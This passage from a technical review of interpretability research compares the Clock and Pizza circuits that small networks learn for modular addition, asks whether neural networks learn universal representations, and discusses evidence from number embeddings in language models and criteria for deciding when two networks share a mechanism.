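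A Clock at this stage would place each pair of inputs on a single circle at the angle w(a + b). Simple neurons can't do this, because they only add a function of a to a function of b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice." The theorem excludes Clock by assuming simple neurons, so this conclusion depends on how strong the evidence is that real first-layer neurons are simple.

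It also concerns Clock as they interpret it from Zhong and colleagues, where the angles are already added before the MLP layer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed also computed the angle sum, but completed it only in the MLP layer. The claim in the workshop abstract is milder: Pizza-like neurons appear in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and logits, under both kinds of attention.

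### Evidence from trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues began with Zhong's released models. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to one group of neurons from each. In Model A, the Pizza, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, as expected for a disc. The same was true of Model B, the supposed Clock.

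They compared these models with two kinds of MLP. MLP-Add, which receives the sum of the two embeddings, also produced a disc. In MLP-Concat, which receives the embeddings side by side, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, the pattern characteristic of a torus.

To show that these were not isolated cases, they trained 703 one-layer networks of each of the four types on addition modulo 59. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. In a neuron with equal phases, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. The pairs for MLP-Add neurons were on the diagonal, those for both transformers clustered around it, and those for MLP-Concat were spread widely.

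They measured the differences between these distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. They also recalculated Zhong's two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. They used all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random sample of 100.

| Comparison | Inputs of strongest activation | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
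|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Add | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

On all three measures, the two transformers are closer to each other than to either MLP. (For the first of these distances between the transformers, the paper gives 0.034 in a table and 0.024 in a figure caption. Either is the smallest in its column.)

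For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues described each shape by its Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has 1, 0 and 0, a circle 1, 1 and 0, and a torus 1, 2 and 1. Across 100 seeds for each design, the first layer was mostly a disc in MLP-Add and both transformers, and a torus in MLP-Concat. From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the transformers had either discs or circles, while MLP-Concat changed directly from a torus to a circle. The method sometimes found discs in the logits too, but in every case the team checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

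However, Betti numbers can't show whether a network's logits follow Clock or Pizza. The two formulas differ by a factor that weakens Pizza's logits as the inputs move apart on the circle. This factor thickens the circle into a ring, but a thick ring and a thin circle both have one piece and one loop, so their Betti numbers are the same.

### How alike are the two kinds of attention?

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. This means little for the strongest activations, because the test used 20,000 points from each distribution and would detect even a slight difference. The gap of 0.775 in gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. The paper's table labels it a "very strong difference," although the text concludes that the two transformers are very close under all metrics.

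Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that Zhong's measures mainly detect whether neurons have equal phases. Learned attention makes it easier for a network to give its neurons unequal phases, which would explain why the scores of such networks vary so widely that neither measure always distinguishes Clock from Pizza. This is a fair objection to using the measures to sort networks into two kinds. But if networks with learned attention range from nearly pure Pizza to something quite different, "the same algorithm" is also a poor description of what they learn.

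The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because the comparison measures the separation between two sets of scores relative to their spread. Two tight clusters can therefore be far apart on this scale even if their scores are similar. Constant attention is further from MLP-Add (1.273) than from learned attention, even though constant attention and MLP-Add both work by adding embeddings, so a large value is not by itself evidence of a different mechanism.

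The gap also can't be attributed to attention alone, because the team trained the two transformers with different settings. The one with learned attention had a learning rate of 0.00075, compared with 0.00025 for the one with constant attention, and its weight decay was 25 times higher. This affects the argument for similarity less, since different settings would be more likely to create differences than to hide them, and McCracken's fits covered many settings. A clean comparison would still use the same settings for both.

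The second-order terms are a more serious difficulty. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons under learned attention combine a simple wave with a wave in a + b. They argue that attention's nonlinearity is too weak here to give every neuron in a group this form, and that simple waves remain the best fit in the first layer. So these networks do contain Clock's multiplication, but it doesn't account for most of the variance.

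The variance a component explains is a poor guide to its importance in this task. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle g, a share sin²(g/2) of its variance falls outside the disc. Model B's figure of over 99% therefore allows typical gaps of up to about 11 degrees and some second-order terms. A component with 1% of the variance has about a tenth of the typical amplitude, which is more than the disc provides for inputs almost opposite each other, such as 4 and 30 at frequency 17.

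Those are the inputs on which Model A failed and Model B did not when Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to one circle. A network that used only the disc would have failed on them too, so the disc is unlikely to be Model B's whole mechanism, though it may be most of what its neurons receive. A direct test would be to delete everything outside the disc from Model B's preactivations and check for blind spots.

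### Networks without circular embeddings

Zhong and colleagues excluded most of their networks because the embeddings did not form clean circles. McCracken and colleagues say they have explained all of these cases. In a network trained modulo 91, they plotted pairs of principal components against each other and found the frequency of each component. When both components had the same frequency, the plot was a circle. When one had frequency 35 and the other 8, the plot combined parts of two circles, which produced a looping curve like those that had puzzled Zhong and colleagues.

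This explanation of how such curves can arise is convincing, and it probably accounts for many of the excluded networks. However, the published plots come from a single network outside the collection that Zhong and colleagues excluded. Some networks in that collection arranged the numbers along a line, and nobody has reported what share of the excluded networks separates into ordinary circles, so a few may use another method.

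### Whether the shared map explains anything

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer a further hypothesis that would unite all four architectures. Each network starts with a and b on two circles, which together make a torus, and ends with the answer on one circle. In between, they propose, every network approximates the same map:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ - x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

If the four inputs are the cosines and sines of wa and wb, the outputs are the cosine and sine of w(a + b). This map is the pair of trigonometric identities in Clock's second step, which express addition modulo p in terms of circles. Any network that places its inputs on circles and its answers on another circle must approximate this map to answer correctly. Agreement on the map therefore adds no information beyond the fact that these networks use circles and answer correctly.

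Their reply is that the architectures break the map into steps differently, some through a disc and others directly from the torus. This claim is substantive, but it reintroduces the differences between the algorithms, because projecting the torus onto a disc discards information. The pairs in Pizza's blind spot, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on the clock face, occupy separate points on the torus but all land at the center of the disc. A network that uses the disc therefore needs other frequencies to answer these pairs, unlike one that works directly from the torus.

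MLP-Concat behaves much as Clock was supposed to. Its groups of neurons respond about equally strongly whatever the difference between the inputs, and its logits form something close to a true circle. There are still two kinds of network, as Zhong and colleagues argued, but the clearest difference is between networks that add the embeddings and networks that keep them separate. Networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention both mostly belong to the first group. Architecture still determines which representation a network learns, and therefore which input pairs are hard.

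### Responses in 2026

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the simple neuron model more than it supports merging Clock and Pizza. Its networks had 512 neurons, added their inputs before the hidden layer, and were trained on addition modulo 23. Every neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as the model requires when s = t. Together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies. The logarithmic rule does not hold for such networks, which agrees with what McCracken and colleagues found for fixed inputs.

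Other results fit the torus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes two-layer networks with separate weights for each input, in which the phases are independent and spread evenly around the circle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof that a ReLU network of such neurons, each with a single frequency and independent random phases, computes modular addition with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The network does not need attention to multiply the inputs.

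*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on modular addition does not always converge to a single frequency. The networks in dispute have hundreds of neurons, so this doesn't undermine the model's fit to them, but it does mean that the task alone does not guarantee simple neurons.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) ran perhaps the most interesting test of a shared algorithm in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They varied the learning rule, the procedure that works out how each neuron should change and then updates its weights. Their networks had two hidden layers, received the inputs side by side, and added modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking (generalizing long after memorizing the training pairs) produced the same Fourier-based computation. But the circuit changed, with the number of neurons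 that effectively took part ranging from about 154 to 254 out of 256 in the first hidden layer.

This supports universality at the level of algorithms for one architecture, but not the view that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm. Sager and colleagues checked separately for Zhong's alternative computation and reported that their networks did not use it. Other researchers still distinguish the two. Memana calls them qualitatively different, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Clock, Pizza and mixtures of the two as distinct outcomes of training.

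### What the view would mean for large models

If the unifying view is right, two circuits that look different may still solve the same task in related ways. One may be a projection of the other, or the same circuit with its inputs in a different order. Comparing individual neurons would miss this, so researchers should compare whole groups of neurons and the shapes they form. The unifying view would also ease the worry that a large model contains many unrelated circuits for each task.

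Knowing that a model combines a few periodic features would help a researcher find the relevant neurons in the next model. It would not reveal which inputs the next model gets wrong if one of its circuits fails, because that depends on whether its representation is a disc, which has blind spots, or a torus, which does not. A safety check that relies on such details would have to be repeated for each model.

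Both teams are careful about how far their results extend. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups, partly because Stander and colleagues found cosets in networks trained on permutations. They have not tested the groups between modular addition and permutations, and Wu and colleagues later found the coset account of permutations incomplete. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that their results restore the possibility that universality is true, but they name the restriction to modular addition as a notable limitation. Their method requires a formula for what each neuron computes. They hope that the general strategy of finding how a representation can vary, then measuring that variation across many networks, will carry over to tasks where no such formula is known.

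## The view that small networks on symmetric tasks exaggerate diversity

One can accept that Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms and still doubt that they are good evidence about large models. On this view, modular addition is unusual because it has many equally good solutions and nothing in the training data favors one over another, so the seed and small details of the setup determine which one a network learns. Text favors some solutions much more strongly, so language models may vary less in what they learn.

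This argument has no single author. Several teams rely on the mathematics at its core, and some of the other reasons are a reconstruction of what a defender of universality could say.

### Why every frequency works equally well

Suppose p is prime and u is any whole number from 1 to p - 1. If a + b = c modulo p, then ua + ub = uc modulo p. Multiplying by u modulo p also sends different numbers to different numbers, so renaming every number n as un leaves the addition table unchanged. With p = 59 and u = 17, for example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 34 + 51 = 26, which is also correct modulo 59.

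This symmetry allows the remapping that McCracken and colleagues use. Reassigning the embedding of each number n to the number un, and moving the logits in the same way, changes a trained network's frequencies but not its accuracy. With u = 17, the main frequencies of Model A, the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, change from 17, 3 and 44 to 1, 21 and 13.

Nothing in training favors either version. The starting weights are random and have the same distribution for every label, the training pairs are a random sample, and weight decay depends only on the sizes of the weights. Every frequency is therefore equally likely to appear. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* contains a formal version of this argument for individual neurons. Shuffling the frequencies does not change the probabilities of a neuron's starting values, and those values determine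 which frequency the neuron learns.

For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, counting k and p - k as one, and 23,751 possible sets of four. If all these sets were equally likely, two runs with different seeds would have a 1 in 23,751 chance of using the same four frequencies and a 53% chance of having none in common.

Renaming links each set to 28 others, which divides the 23,751 sets into 819 families of 29. Symmetry makes the sets within a family equally likely, but some families may be more likely than others. McCracken and colleagues found differences of this kind in networks trained modulo 91. Those that used frequency 2 were less likely to use frequency 1 or 4 as well, probably because related frequencies raise the logits of the same wrong answers. However large such differences are modulo 59, no set of four can have more than a 1 in 29 chance, so two seeds that each learn four frequencies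 will learn the same four at most 3.4% of the time.

McCracken and colleagues found that all frequencies were about equally common modulo both 89 and 91. Symmetry guarantees this result for the prime 89 but not for 91. A multiplier shuffles the numbers modulo 91 only if it shares no factor with 91, and no such multiplier can turn frequency 7 into frequency 1. The even distribution for 91 is therefore a real finding about training.

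Differences in frequency between seeds are thus weak evidence against universality, because the task makes them almost inevitable.

### What the symmetry leaves unexplained

Renaming cannot turn a Clock into a Pizza, so the symmetry argument does not explain why the attention rate and width affect which of the two a network learns. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, calculated over all inputs, are exactly the same for a renamed network as for the original.

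The argument also doesn't explain why the permutation networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned different representations with different seeds. The sign representation uses single numbers and the standard representation uses four-by-four matrices, so no renaming of the permutations that preserves composition turns one into the other.

The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, even though Chughtai and colleagues calculated that the other performs better for the same total size of weights. Chance therefore affects which solution a network learns even when the solutions differ in quality, so symmetry increases the variation between seeds but is not its only source.

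### Other reasons to expect less freedom in large models

Another reason is that the labels are arbitrary. Networks usually receive each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Such a list contains every frequency at equal strength, so the inputs don't favor using any one frequency over the others.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that can favor some frequencies over others. They represented each number by a shifted copy of one fixed pattern, whose frequencies can differ in strength. They proved that a two-layer network with very small starting weights learns the frequencies one at a time, in an order that depends on their strengths. An experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) used a pattern for p = 20 with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 at strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned its features in distinct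 steps.

This shows that unequal inputs, rather than the random seed, can determine which frequencies the network learns. However, the setup makes this effect especially strong because the network's outputs must follow the same pattern as its inputs, so learning a strong frequency reduces the error more than learning a weak one.

Even the order of the training examples can influence which solution a network learns. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes networks that learn addition modulo 9,973. When the examples came in an order based on steps of 99, the 14 strongest frequencies at the end of training were all multiples of 101, the frequency of a wave that repeats about every 99 numbers. With a fixed random order, the strongest frequency by the seventh pass through the data was 2,205, which was already the dominant frequency in that ordering. If such a faint asymmetry can influence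 the solution, the much larger ones in natural text could easily favor the same solution in every model.

Three further reasons are plausible but belong to the reconstruction.

- A toy network learns one task. Its embedding of 12 only has to support modular addition, whereas a language model uses the same number for months, prices, ages and page numbers. A representation that suits one of these uses but hinders the others would be costly.
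- Features in a toy network hardly compete for space. All 29 circles for p = 59 fit into 58 dimensions, and the embeddings have 128. A language model has to fit far more features into its embeddings, so it may be unable to afford a wasteful solution.
- A toy network sees no surrounding data. Text contains many clues about numbers, such as the special role of round ones, that could make some periods more useful than others.

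Competition for space could also have the opposite effect if each model drops something different to save space. Only experiments on language models can test these predictions.

### Number embeddings in language models

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test. It examines the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token (a unit of text with its own embedding) in the Llama 3 models. Its main idea is to separate two kinds of agreement between models.

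Spectral convergence means that the number embeddings of different models have peaks at the same periods. Fu and colleagues measured how strongly the embeddings vary at each frequency as the numbers run from 0 to 999. Every model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same peaks appeared when they counted how often each number occurs in the training text.

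Geometric convergence means that different models arrange their number embeddings so that a linear classifier can read remainders from them. Cohen's kappa corrects the classifier's accuracy for guessing, so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. With ten possible remainders, an accuracy of 86.9% gives a kappa of 85.4%.

A peak at some period does not guarantee that a linear classifier can read the remainder. Fu and colleagues proved this with embeddings that place the numbers on a single line. Suppose a number's position is 5 times its last digit, plus B times the number of complete tens. The peak at period 10 is equally strong for B = 0.03 and B = 50. With B = 0.03, the numbers that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, well away from the others, and a linear classifier can read every last digit. With B = 50, the ten digits repeat in order along the line, and no linear classifier can exceed 10.9%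 accuracy.

### What determines whether remainders are readable

Fu and colleagues then trained their own models, most with about 300 million parameters (adjustable weights), on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They changed one factor at a time. To test the effect of the data, they removed different kinds of information from the text while keeping the transformer architecture and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) fixed.

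| Change to the training data | Kappa for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Context limited to 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context limited to 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% |
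| Every number replaced at random | About 0% |

The random replacements kept each number as common as before but removed every other clue to its meaning. The peaks remained, so they require only the uneven frequencies of numbers in text. Readable remainders require more, and both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby contribute to them. Swapping numbers between documents preserved realistic sequences of numbers but separated them from their surrounding words, and kappa fell by about two-thirds. When no two numbers could interact, the model could still learn from the surrounding words and reached 45.0%.

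Scores also varied with architecture and optimizer, although the peaks were nearly identical throughout. The transformer scored 85.4% with the Muon optimizer and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. Of two recent recurrent architectures, Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon (77.8% versus 69.7%), but Mamba-2 did better with AdamW (80.1% versus 76.7%).

The exception was the LSTM, an older recurrent architecture. Trained on the same text, it had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer, but its remainders were unreadable. Numbers with the same last digit were spread so widely that the ten classes overlapped. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, raised kappa to 39% for remainders modulo 10 and 85% for remainders modulo 2.

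This result fits poorly with the view that rich data removes the diversity seen in toy networks. All these models learned from the same natural text, yet whether a feature was present in usable form still depended on the architecture. On the other hand, the modern architectures differed only in degree, and adding a standard component partly repaired the LSTM. The averages also hide any variation between copies of a model trained from different seeds, and that variation would be the most direct evidence about universality.

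Fu and colleagues also tested eight published models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. For remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, kappa was at least 98.4% in every model. For remainders modulo 3, it ranged from chance in GPT-2 to 99.8% in Llama-3-8B. Only DeepSeek-V3 had readable remainders modulo 7, with a kappa of 84.4%. So the results were very similar across models for the remainders that decimal notation makes prominent, but varied for others. Model size does not fully explain the differences, because Mamba-2.8B scored 99.4% modulo 3 while the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B scored only 48.5%.

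There is some evidence that the readable features are useful. When Fu and colleagues further trained the original-text model and the random-replacement model on addition, the original-text model learned much faster. But random replacement removes almost all the information about numbers in the text, so the missing remainders may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Learning addition without text

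In separate experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size only on addition. They used two seeds for each combination of task and optimizer, which is enough to reveal variation but not to measure how common it is.

One task was to add numbers of up to nine digits. The models read long numbers in chunks of three digits, so each chunk of the answer is the sum of two chunks plus any carry, modulo 1,000. The task therefore implicitly includes modular addition. All the runs developed the same peaks and had nearly perfect kappas for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

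The other task used only numbers whose sum was at most 999, so every number was a single token and no sum wrapped around. Here the representations varied with both seed and optimizer, and kappa stayed near chance for every modulus. Under Muon, the peaks appeared at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. Under AdamW, one run suddenly generalized after memorizing its training examples, while the other never fully learned even its training examples.

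Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the numbers are split into tokens. A further experiment on six-digit addition supports this explanation. A model whose tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks learned the usual features, while one whose tokenizer kept most numbers as single tokens did not.

These experiments suggest that the objection puts too much weight on symmetry. Ordinary addition up to 999 has none of the symmetry described above. Every number is a sum of ones, so any renaming that preserves addition must leave every number unchanged. Yet this was the task on which the runs disagreed. The networks also had hundreds of millions of parameters, which is not small by the standards of this debate. The runs more likely disagreed because the task didn't determine which representation the networks would use. Some of the disagreement may also reflect failed training,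 since at least one run never learned to add.

Nine-digit addition, on which the runs agreed, is also a single artificial task with no surrounding text. Unlike plain modular addition, it has carries, which break the symmetry. For example, 400 + 400 carries nothing, but multiplying both numbers by 7 modulo 1,000 gives 800 + 800, which carries 1. A model therefore can't shuffle the numbers freely.

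Agreement on remainders is also a looser standard than agreement on frequencies. On a circle for the numbers modulo 1,000, frequencies 100 and 300 both place the ten last digits at ten separate points. The classifier would succeed with either, so two models could pass the test with different frequencies.

The number base affects which features appear. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Classifiers could perfectly read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from the base 10 models, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 from the base 15 models. In base 16, the classifiers did no better than chance, and the spectral peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies.

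Their explanation is that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), so a network can divide the task into smaller ones. This is impossible for 16, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. The results for bases 10 and 15 strongly suggest that the task determines the periods. The explanation for base 16 is less convincing, because a prime such as 59 does not split either, yet networks trained on primes still learn periodic features.

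### How text can favor one frequency

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how the statistics of text can settle a choice that modular addition leaves open. Language models place the months of the year on a circle in calendar order, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to how often pairs of months appear near each other in text. That frequency depends mainly on the time between the two months, so moving every month forward by the same amount hardly changes the statistics, a property the researchers call translation symmetry.

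They proved their results for word embedding models, simple systems that learn only from which words occur together. If the statistics have exact translation symmetry on a cycle, the embeddings have to consist of circles with whole-number frequencies. How large each circle is depends on how co-occurrence falls with distance. For an exponential fall, and many evenly spaced words, the variance of the circle with frequency n is proportional to

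1 / (1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ is larger the more slowly co-occurrence falls. With σ = 1, the circle that goes round once a year has 3.7 times the variance of the one that goes round twice, and 8.3 times that of the one that goes round three times. The slowest frequency always comes out on top, whatever the seed.

The months have only one of the two symmetries of modular addition. Both keep their structure under a shift, which in the addition table means that adding s to a and t to b adds s + t to the answer. Only the addition table also keeps its structure under multiplication. If we number the months from 1 to 12 and multiply by 5, the neighbors January and February become May and October, which are five months apart. These two pairs are used very differently in text, so the frequencies are not interchangeable for months, unlike in modular addition.

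The predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The shapes were also surprisingly robust. Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics on months occurring with other months from a Wikipedia vocabulary of 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the right order on a circle. (They left out May because it has other meanings.) The information came from seasonal words such as "ski", which occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach", which shows the opposite pattern. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

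This is good support for the claim that surrounding data reduces diversity. Many words carry the same information about the seasons, so different models learn the same feature, even from damaged data sets. It also gives a reason to expect models with different architectures to agree.

The theory does not, however, cover how a language model adjusts a word's representation to its context, such as when a sentence shows that "May" is a month. It also predicts mainly slow waves, whereas the peaks that Fu and colleagues found in number embeddings are fast, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A smooth fall in co-occurrence would leave those peaks weak, so they must come from something else in the text, such as how often round numbers appear. Finally, the theory explains features but not circuits. Two models could have the same circle of months and still use different circuits to work out which month comes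 five months after November.

### Whether symmetry also exaggerates agreement

Symmetric tasks may also make features look more universal than they are. Networks trained on modular addition nearly always learn sine waves, but the proofs that they should depend on the symmetry of the task.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks learn waves when other solutions also answer every pair correctly. Their explanation depends on the margin, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer on the input pair where that lead is smallest. Under very weak regularization (a penalty on large weights), the best solution has the largest margin for a given total size of weights. For networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p - 1) neurons that square their inputs, they found that each neuron uses a single frequency in every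 solution with the largest possible margin.

The proof gives all input pairs equal weight, which is justified because the task is symmetric. A neuron's contribution to the average margin is then a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three strengths, which measure how much the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer vary at that frequency. A neuron therefore contributes more when its weights are concentrated on one frequency. If it divides them evenly between two, each strength shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product falls to 35% of the single-frequency value, so the two products together total 71% of it.

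The theorem also requires at least one neuron for every frequency. With p = 59 and at least 232 neurons, all such networks would use the same 29 frequencies, and the differences between seeds would disappear. The wide network of He and colleagues, which used every available frequency, fits this prediction. Symmetry therefore leads to different features only when something else, such as trainable embeddings, restricts the network to a few frequencies.

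The corresponding theorem for permutations suggests that small networks may exaggerate diversity. For S5 it requires 1,190 neurons, and the solution with the largest margin then uses every representation except the trivial one, which has the same value for every permutation. The network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed in most detail had only 128 neurons, so some of the variation they found between seeds might disappear in much wider networks. However, their networks used ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, which the theorem does not cover.

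Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, derive wave patterns in a network's weights from symmetry, without considering training. Suppose a network's output stays the same when its input undergoes any of a finite set of transformations, such as rotations of an image. Under certain conditions, each unit's weights must follow one of the natural wave patterns of those transformations. The main condition is that two sets of weights of the same size can produce the same function only if they are rotated versions of each other, unit by unit. Some specialized networks and single layers satisfy this condition, but ordinary deep networks only partly do. Marchetti and colleagues offer this result to explain universality, including the similar edge detectors in image models and animal brains.

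If symmetry is the reason networks agree, we have less reason to expect agreement on tasks without it. Recalling the capital of each country, for example, has no transformation that leaves the task unchanged. The choice of task could then explain the general algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues found in all their networks as much as it explains the differences between seeds.

The two objections are compatible because they concern different symmetries. In modular addition, the shift symmetry pushes every network toward waves, and the multiplication symmetry leaves the choice of frequency to chance. The task may therefore overstate how often networks learn the same kind of feature and understate how often they learn the same specific feature. The months have only the shift symmetry, so we should expect networks to agree on both the kind of feature and the specific features. Most of what a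 language model learns has neither symmetry, so these proofs do not apply to it, though networks may still agree for other reasons. Karkada and colleagues point out that language models also have a regular geometry for hierarchical concepts, which nobody has yet explained.

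## What counts as the same mechanism

According to McCracken and colleagues, researchers who say that networks develop similar internal structures seldom specify what "similar" means. Whether Clock and Pizza count as similar depends on the level of description.

### Five levels of description

| Level | What two networks must have in common | Clock and Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | The answer to every pair of inputs | Same, if both networks are fully accurate |
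| Abstract algorithm | The overall strategy | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Representation geometry | The shapes that groups of neurons form | Nearly the same under constant and learned attention, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Circuit | The steps that the components carry out | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Weights | The individual numbers | Different, but so are two Pizza networks with different seeds |

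Zhong's position does not fit neatly into one row. Clock and Pizza differ in their circuits, since Clock multiplies and Pizza takes absolute values. But Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its pattern of logits, because many different circuits would produce that pattern.

Zhong and colleagues reason that a circuit that treats a and b alike and forms a weighted sum of their cosines and sines can use only cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, so the weighted sum is zero when the inputs lie opposite each other. Every circuit of this kind therefore has the same blind spot. The proof covers only the linear step, and they note that a network with ReLUs can treat its inputs alike overall without doing so in every small region. They still observed the pattern in trained networks.

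### Too fine and too coarse

Almost any two networks are different if we compare their weights. Even reordering the 512 neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the table of weights but not what the network computes.

If we compare networks only by their answers, all accurate networks have the same mechanism. A table that stores the answers to all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 would count as the same mechanism as Clock, although it does no arithmetic.

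A description can also sound like an algorithm but be too coarse. Every neuron that follows a wave responds to approximate cosets, and any network that uses circles and answers correctly approximates the map from a torus to a circle. McCracken and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the hardware carries out the solution. They place their algorithm on the first, or computational, level. But every accurate network solves the same problem, so their claim is informative only if the algorithm belongs on the second level.

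### A working criterion

A reasonable middle course is to count two networks as sharing a mechanism when one description predicts how both respond to interventions and where both fail. An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's weights or activations, such as deleting one circle from its embeddings. The network with reordered neurons passes this test, but the stored table fails because deleting one of its entries spoils only one answer, while deleting a frequency from a Clock network affects every logit.

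The description has to be specific enough to be wrong. Consider the formula

|cos(w(a-b)/2)|ˢ cos(w(a+b-c)).

The formula gives Clock's logits when s = 0 and Pizza's when s = 1, so in a sense it describes both. But we have to measure s before we can use it to predict whether a network has blind spots. Differences in frequency matter less, because renaming the numbers can change the frequency but not s. Under the criterion, two Pizza networks with different frequencies share a mechanism, but a pure Clock and a pure Pizza do not.

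### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher specifies an algorithm with intermediate variables and a mapping from the network's activations to the values of those variables. As Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the mapping is consistent if running the network for a step and then translating its activations into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for a step.

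An interchange intervention tests the mapping by moving activations from one run of the network into another. Take a network that adds three numbers modulo 12. It might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Either way, it answers 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. To find out which it does:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 7, and record the neurons that supposedly hold the intermediate sum.
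2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
3. Look at the answer. If the neurons hold a + b, the network now has 9 where it had 3, adds c = 3 and answers 0. If they hold b + c, it has 0 where it had 5, adds a = 1 and answers 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Two networks can then count as sharing a mechanism if the same algorithm scores highly in both.

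This makes the criterion precise but does not settle which level to use. An algorithm whose only variable is the final answer would pass in any accurate network. Méloux and colleagues also point out that the score ignores activations outside the mapping, whereas full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all the network's states.

### Applying the criterion to Clock and Pizza

Inputs that lie opposite each other on the circle are a good test of whether a network is a Clock or a Pizza. Suppose a network adds on the clock face with a single circle of frequency 1, and we copy its state for 1 + 7, recorded just after it combines the inputs, into a run on 2 + 5. If the network is a Clock, the state is an angle of 240 degrees, and the network answers 8 with a logit of 1. If it is a Pizza, the state is the center of the circle, and every candidate answer gets a logit of 0. If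 the source were 10 + 3 instead, both would answer 1, the Clock with a logit of 1 and the Pizza with a logit of 0.26.

In a simpler intervention, Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to one circle, and only Model A failed at Pizza's blind spots. The Pizza description also predicts that the accompanying circles should repair Model A. Adding three of them to its three main circles brought its accuracy to 100%. The formula for accompanying circles explained over 97% of the variance in the logits that each accompanying circle produced alone.

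Whether the logits depend on a - b is more contested. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues added up the outputs of a group of neurons with the same frequency for every pair of inputs. In both models, the total was highest when a and b were equal and fell as they moved apart on the circle. They concluded that both models' logits depend on the distance between the inputs, a dependence that Zhong and colleagues had treated as distinctive of Pizza.

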